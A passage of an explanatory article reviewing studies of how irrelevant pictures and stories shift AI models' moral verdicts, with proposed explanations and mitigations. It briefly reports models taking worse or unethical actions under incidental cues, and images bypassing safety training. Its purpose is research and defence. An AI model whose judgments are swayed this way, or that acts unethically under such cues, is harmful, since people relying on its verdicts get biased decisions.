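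Another safeguard is to test a surprising result on new material. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful training had lowered a model's score on one set of questions by about 18 points. Because that set had stood out from several others, Kaplan wrote new questions and tested again. The drop was still clear but smaller, at 12 points. In an experiment on pictures, the equivalent would be to find new photographs of rubbish rather than only asking about the old ones again.

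## What causes the shifts, and what reduces them?

Nobody has established why an irrelevant picture changes a model's moral verdict. Researchers have suggested at least five explanations, and several could be true at once. They differ in what they predict for questions that have nothing to do with morality. Suppose a model sees the woman with the wallet on a clean street and on a dirty one, and has to say whether the wallet is leather or fabric and whether her coat is attractive. Taken alone, each explanation predicts the following:

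| Explanation | Leather or fabric? | Is the coat attractive? |
|---|---|---|
| Any irrelevant input distracts the model | Changes if the answer was close | Changes, in no particular direction |
| The tone of the input carries over into the answer | Little change | Less attractive on the dirty street |
| The model associates bad settings with bad conduct | Little change | Little change |
| The picture activates an internal representation of an emotion | Little change | Probably less attractive |
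| Safety training covers images less well than text | No change | No change |

No published experiment appears to have included all these questions about the same pictures. The evidence comes from separate studies, most of which lacked either pictures or moral questions.

### Distraction by any irrelevant input

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* tested the effect of distractions on science questions, not moral ones. Its benchmark, I-ScienceQA, adds unhelpful sentences or computer-generated pictures, such as landscapes and abstract art, to the questions. An unrelated picture lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.0%, but it lowered the smallest InternVL2 model's accuracy from 85.6% to 79.7%.

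Added sentences usually lowered accuracy more than added pictures did, but many of the sentences were misleading as well as irrelevant, like the claim that the Earth is flat. For one reasoning model, contradictory sentences lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and irrelevant ones by 1.3, while complete non sequiturs did not lower it. On a second set of questions, about real-world scenes, pictures had the larger effect. An unrelated picture lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by about 10 points, and added text lowered it by about 5.

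Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, give a more exact account of what distraction does to an answer. They asked yes-or-no questions about pictures, again with no moral content, and added random passages of encyclopedia text. For each question they calculated the decision margin,

m = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive margin means the model favours "yes", and a larger one means it is more confident. The margin with the irrelevant text, m_c, turned out to be close to a simple function of the margin without it, m_0:

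m_c ≈ a × m_0 + b.

The slope, a, measures how much of the original preference remains. The intercept, b, is a push towards one answer, whatever the question. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions about which objects are in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. A "yes" with 80% probability has a margin of 1.39, which becomes −0.29, so the probability falls to 43% and the answer flips. A "yes" with 99% probability falls to 81% and does not flip. A "yes" stays "yes" only if its original margin is above −b/a, or 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 87%. Flips were indeed most common among answers with small original margins.

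Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises from attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each part of its input. Attention weights add up to one, so additional tokens take some weight away from the picture and the question. They offer this as a rough, unproven explanation. It would account for why shuffled, meaningless text had much the same effect as ordinary text.

A visual feature that makes a model more likely to answer "no" could easily seem to change its moral judgment. The model would look more lenient if asked "Was this wrong?" and harsher if asked "Was this acceptable?" Asking both questions would reveal the bias towards "no".

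How a prompt introduces extra text can affect a model's answers more than the text itself. Qwen2-VL 7B's flip rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 42.0% when a line before the extra text described it as a caption "possibly related to the image". InternVL3's flip rate hardly changed. The extra sentence in Shaw and colleagues' picture prompts may have had a similar effect.

General distraction is a good explanation for most of the movement in hard dilemmas, where neutral pictures moved the models' choices nearly as much as unpleasant ones. It does not explain as easily why, in clear-cut cases, unpleasant pictures lowered the probability of the better action more than neutral pictures did in all three models. Shaw and colleagues' appendix describes a mixed-effects analysis with distractors and scenarios as random factors, so the significance test for that difference already accounts for variation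 between photographs and does not treat repeated pictures as independent. Unpleasant pictures may simply be more distracting, but that would still have to depend on something about their content.

### Tone that carries over into the answer

*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) introduced expression leakage and measured it without pictures or moral questions. Models of up to 8 billion parameters completed phrases such as "Her passion is", either alone or after an unrelated sentence, such as one about losing one's keys. A separate program rated the tone of each completion.

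The leakage rate is the share of cases in which the completion moved towards the tone of the added sentence, so 50% would mean no leakage. The rate ranged from 65% to 77% on the 60 phrases the researchers wrote. Negative sentences generally leaked more than positive ones. Shaw and colleagues found a similar imbalance, since pleasant pictures hardly differed from neutral ones.

Some of this leakage may be good writing rather than a mistake. After the sentence "She received an angry phone call", one model completed "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about the woman's husband. The two sentences read like the start of a story, so a gloomy continuation fits. This does not justify leakage when a model is choosing whether to run over a pedestrian.

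Shaw and colleagues' text experiments also suggest that a story's tone matters more than its subject matter. When the models judged other people's everyday conduct, all ten unpleasant stories made "It's wrong" more likely on average, and nine of the ten pleasant stories made it less likely. But when models choose between actions, they answer with a letter such as A or B, which has no tone of its own. Leakage could explain those choices only if an unpleasant picture made models more likely to pick whichever option describes something unpleasant. Researchers could test this with choices that have no moral stakes, such as a walk in the rain or a walk in the sun.

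### Associations learned in training

A model may also have learned from its training data that bad things happen in bad places. Shaw and colleagues suggest a version of this idea, which they did not test. In their account, stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behaviour, so a model trained to produce likely text may assign the worse action a higher probability after an unpleasant scene.

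This explanation fits the models' choices of action, but if a bad experience serves as an excuse, it is unclear why models condemn other people more after reading about one. Perhaps bleak stories also contain more condemnation. However, an explanation that can add a new association for every result is hard to disprove, so it needs to be tested against a prediction made in advance. If squalor is associated with misconduct, a photograph of garbage should change verdicts more than an equally unpleasant photograph of a gravestone. If only tone matters, the two should have about the same effect.

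Research on word ratings shows that what a picture depicts can push a model's answers in a consistent direction. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models rated words from 1 to 7 on how easily they bring an image to mind. The models were supposed to judge the word alone, but they also saw a blank white image or a photograph retrieved for that word. The study included no moral questions.

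Fifty people did the same task with 500 of the words, and the photographs influenced their ratings less than they influenced the models'. When the photograph had nothing to do with the word, people's ratings were only 0.05 points higher than with the white image, while the five models' ratings were 0.30 to 1.65 points higher. When the photograph clearly matched the word, people's ratings rose by 0.51 points and the models' by 0.52 to 1.91.

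Jiang and colleagues also paired each word with a photograph retrieved for a different word. These mismatched photographs increased errors too, but did not consistently raise ratings. General distraction and a learned link between picture and answer can therefore occur in the same experiment, and this kind of comparison can separate them. A similar test of moral judgments might compare the effect of rubbish with that of an equally conspicuous object unrelated to wrongdoing.

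### Internal representations of emotion

According to Shaw and colleagues' summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) suggests that language models have internal representations that tend to become active in situations associated with a particular emotion. Representations related to emotions such as desperation may lead models to take unethical actions.

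Such representations could be how tone affects an answer or how an association affects a verdict, so this explanation partly overlaps with the previous two. It also leaves a gap, because a photograph of garbage suggests disgust rather than desperation. To fill that gap, researchers would need to check whether the photograph activates a representation of disgust, then suppress that representation and see whether the original verdict returns.

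Jiang and colleagues examined the internal states of one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. A white image or random noise left the model's final internal state close to its state without an image, while a real photograph changed it much more. This shows that the content of a picture alters the model's processing of an unrelated question, but not that emotion is involved.

### Weaker safety training on images

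Yang and colleagues argue that images bypass safety training, and they suspect this is because developers apply that training mostly to text. They add that image encoders learn from large, unfiltered collections of web pictures and may keep their biases. Their study covered both images and moral verdicts but did not vary safety training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Yang and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that the problem is safety training that works on text but fails on images. If it were, a model with little safety training should show only a small difference between the two. Yet LLaVA-v1.6-34B, which they included as a research model with minimal filtering, showed the most extreme change between text and images. Similar gaps appear in school mathematics, where safety training has no obvious role, which suggests a more general weakness in using information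 from pictures.

Weak protection on the image side is even less helpful for explaining the effects of irrelevant material. Unpleasant stories had larger effects than unpleasant pictures, and misleading sentences reversed more verdicts when typed than when printed on the image, whereas weak image protection would suggest the opposite. It may still matter for requests that a model should refuse, but none of these studies of incidental features tested such requests.

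### Instructions to ignore the distraction

Telling a model to disregard irrelevant material is the cheapest remedy, and it does not work reliably. Shaw and colleagues tried it in clear-cut scenarios, with stories as the distractors rather than pictures. The table gives the average absolute shift after unpleasant stories and the valence effect (the drop from neutral to unpleasant stories), both in percentage points:

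| Model | Absolute shift, normal prompt | Absolute shift, told to ignore | Valence effect, normal prompt | Valence effect, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.31 | 5.41 | 2.31 | 3.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.70 | 32.08 | 9.05 | 7.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.07 | 5.19 | 3.36 | 3.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.83 |

With the instruction to ignore the story, the absolute shift grew in three of the four models, but the valence effect shrank slightly in three of the four. The instruction may therefore have slightly reduced the effect of unpleasantness while itself shifting the models' choices. Even when there was no story to ignore, it lowered Gemma's average probability of choosing the better action from 97.5% to 95.5%.

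Köprü and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a similar instruction either, although their introduction presents prompting as a way to reduce leakage. On science questions with an unrelated picture, the instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL 2B from 63.3% to 73.8%. But the picture had not lowered that model's accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some other way. It made the larger Qwen2-VL 7B slightly worse.

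The word-rating study shows that such an instruction can make some judgments worse. Photographs made Qwen2.5-VL worse at rating how concrete abstract words are, but better at rating concrete words, where its typical error fell from 1.14 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When Jiang and colleagues told the model that the image might be irrelevant and that it should rate only the word, its ratings of abstract words improved a little and its ratings of concrete words got worse. In a moral case, a similar instruction could make a model disregard relevant details, such as the rubbish around the toddler, along with irrelevant ones, such as the rubbish beside the wallet.

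Liu and colleagues, the team behind the ticks and crosses, tried three methods on moral verdicts that their alterations had already changed:

| Method | Changed verdicts restored |
|---|---|
| Tell the model beforehand to follow its safety policies and disregard malicious content | 21.6% |
| Have it review its answer against its ethical guidelines and correct it | 37.6% |
| Have it restate the text and image, discard malicious content, then answer | 31.1% |

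These averages cover all five of the researchers' alterations, three of which were textual, so they do not show how well the methods work for images. Self-correction did especially well when the researchers forced the model to begin its reply with a misleading phrase, an alteration that does not involve images. Two of the instructions also refer to malicious content, and a model could reasonably classify a dirty street as not malicious.

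The percentages need a control. With only two possible verdicts, a model that answered at random the second time would restore about half of the changed verdicts. Asking the model again without any advice would show how much the methods add. The percentages also count only verdicts that had changed, so they would not fall if a method upset many stable verdicts.

### Reasoning, larger models and further training

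Reasoning before answering did little to reduce the shifts in Qwen3 4B, the only model Shaw and colleagues tested for this. After unpleasant stories, its average absolute shift was 5.25 points with reasoning and 5.01 without. On the science questions with added sentences, two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters lost about 6 points of accuracy, about as much as a non-reasoning model of the same size, while OpenAI's o4-mini lost less than half a point. Stronger reasoning models may do better, but o4-mini differs from the others in too many ways to attribute its smaller loss to reasoning.

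Larger models are often steadier, but there are clear exceptions. In clear-cut scenarios, the valence effect of stories fell from 4.5 points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.2 in the largest (32 billion parameters). In the Gemma family, the effect was 2.3 points in the 4B model and 10.9 in the 27B model. The smallest Gemma model showed almost no effect, but only because it chose the better action about half the time regardless of the text it was given.

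Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, has no consistent effect. After unpleasant stories, the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 30.7 points on average and the untuned version by 7.1. In Shaw and colleagues' detailed figures, Qwen3 4B shifted less with tuning (5.1 points) than without it (7.4), although they also name it as a model that tuning may have made more sensitive. The comparison is difficult because the untuned models were much less sure of the better action to begin with.

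Wang and colleagues tried to undo the effect with arithmetic. Once they had estimated a and b on some questions, they reversed the change on others:

corrected margin = (m_c − b) / a.

For LLaVA on questions about objects, this correction cut the flip rate from 16.6% to 6.1%. Estimates from one benchmark also helped on three others. Much of the change is therefore regular enough to reverse, but the correction is not a practical remedy because it would also remove the influence of useful context. Someone would have to know beforehand that the added text is irrelevant, and could then delete the text instead.

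### Extracting the facts before judging

Shaw and colleagues suggest collecting the facts and judging the case in separate steps, though they did not test this. One model would record the relevant facts from the photograph on a short form. A second model, or the same one in a new conversation, would judge the case from the form alone. If the form has no field for the state of the street, rubbish in the photograph cannot directly affect the judgment.

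The nearest test with images and moral verdicts is Liu and colleagues' third method, which restored 31.1% of changed verdicts. But the model restated everything and judged it in the same conversation, with the original picture still available. Yang and colleagues' caption condition removed the picture and largely preserved the models' sensitivity to the number of lives, but their preferences between groups of people still weakened.

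Those captions were long descriptions rather than short forms. A free description may even make the shifts larger by turning litter in the background into the words "a filthy street", since models often respond more strongly to words than to pictures. The litter can also bias the first step. If it makes the model more likely to report that the owner looked unhappy, the model will treat that error as fact in the second step.

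A short form may leave out relevant details, as may the lists of facts used in testing. A longer form would catch more of them but also let more irrelevant details through. Letting the second model request further facts is a reasonable compromise, provided that each request is for something specific, such as whether the owner seemed to be under pressure, and the model does not receive the photograph itself.

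### Training on pairs of images

Developers could instead train a model on pairs of photographs that differ only in an incidental feature and penalise it for treating them differently. A simple version would minimise

error on the correct verdicts + k × (p_clean − p_dirty)²,

where p_clean and p_dirty are the probabilities of "wrong" for the two streets, and k sets how much consistency matters. There appears to be no published study that has done this for moral verdicts.

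The closest evidence comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who gave two models further training on science questions with distracting pictures. On new questions with an added picture, LLaVA 7B's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 64.6%, and Qwen2-VL 7B's from 81.4% to 86.5%. Most of the improvement probably came from practice with science questions, because in their main experiment the added picture had lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only about 3 points and had not lowered Qwen2-VL's. They conclude that such training can teach models to ignore distractions. Training a second copy of each model on the same questions without distractions would show how much the distractions contributed.

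Training on pairs is riskier than giving a bad instruction because its effects persist across prompts. The simplest way for the model to satisfy the consistency term is to ignore the picture altogether. Less drastically, it could learn that rubbish never matters. A model trained only on the wallet cases, where rubbish is irrelevant, might then disregard the rubbish in the toddler's flat, where it is a reason for concern.

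The training set therefore also needs pairs in which the same feature should change the verdict, such as a small child in a clean flat and in a filthy one. People have to label each of these pairs with how much the verdict should change. The final check should use features and settings absent from training, since a model that has learned to ignore rubbish bags may still react to graffiti.
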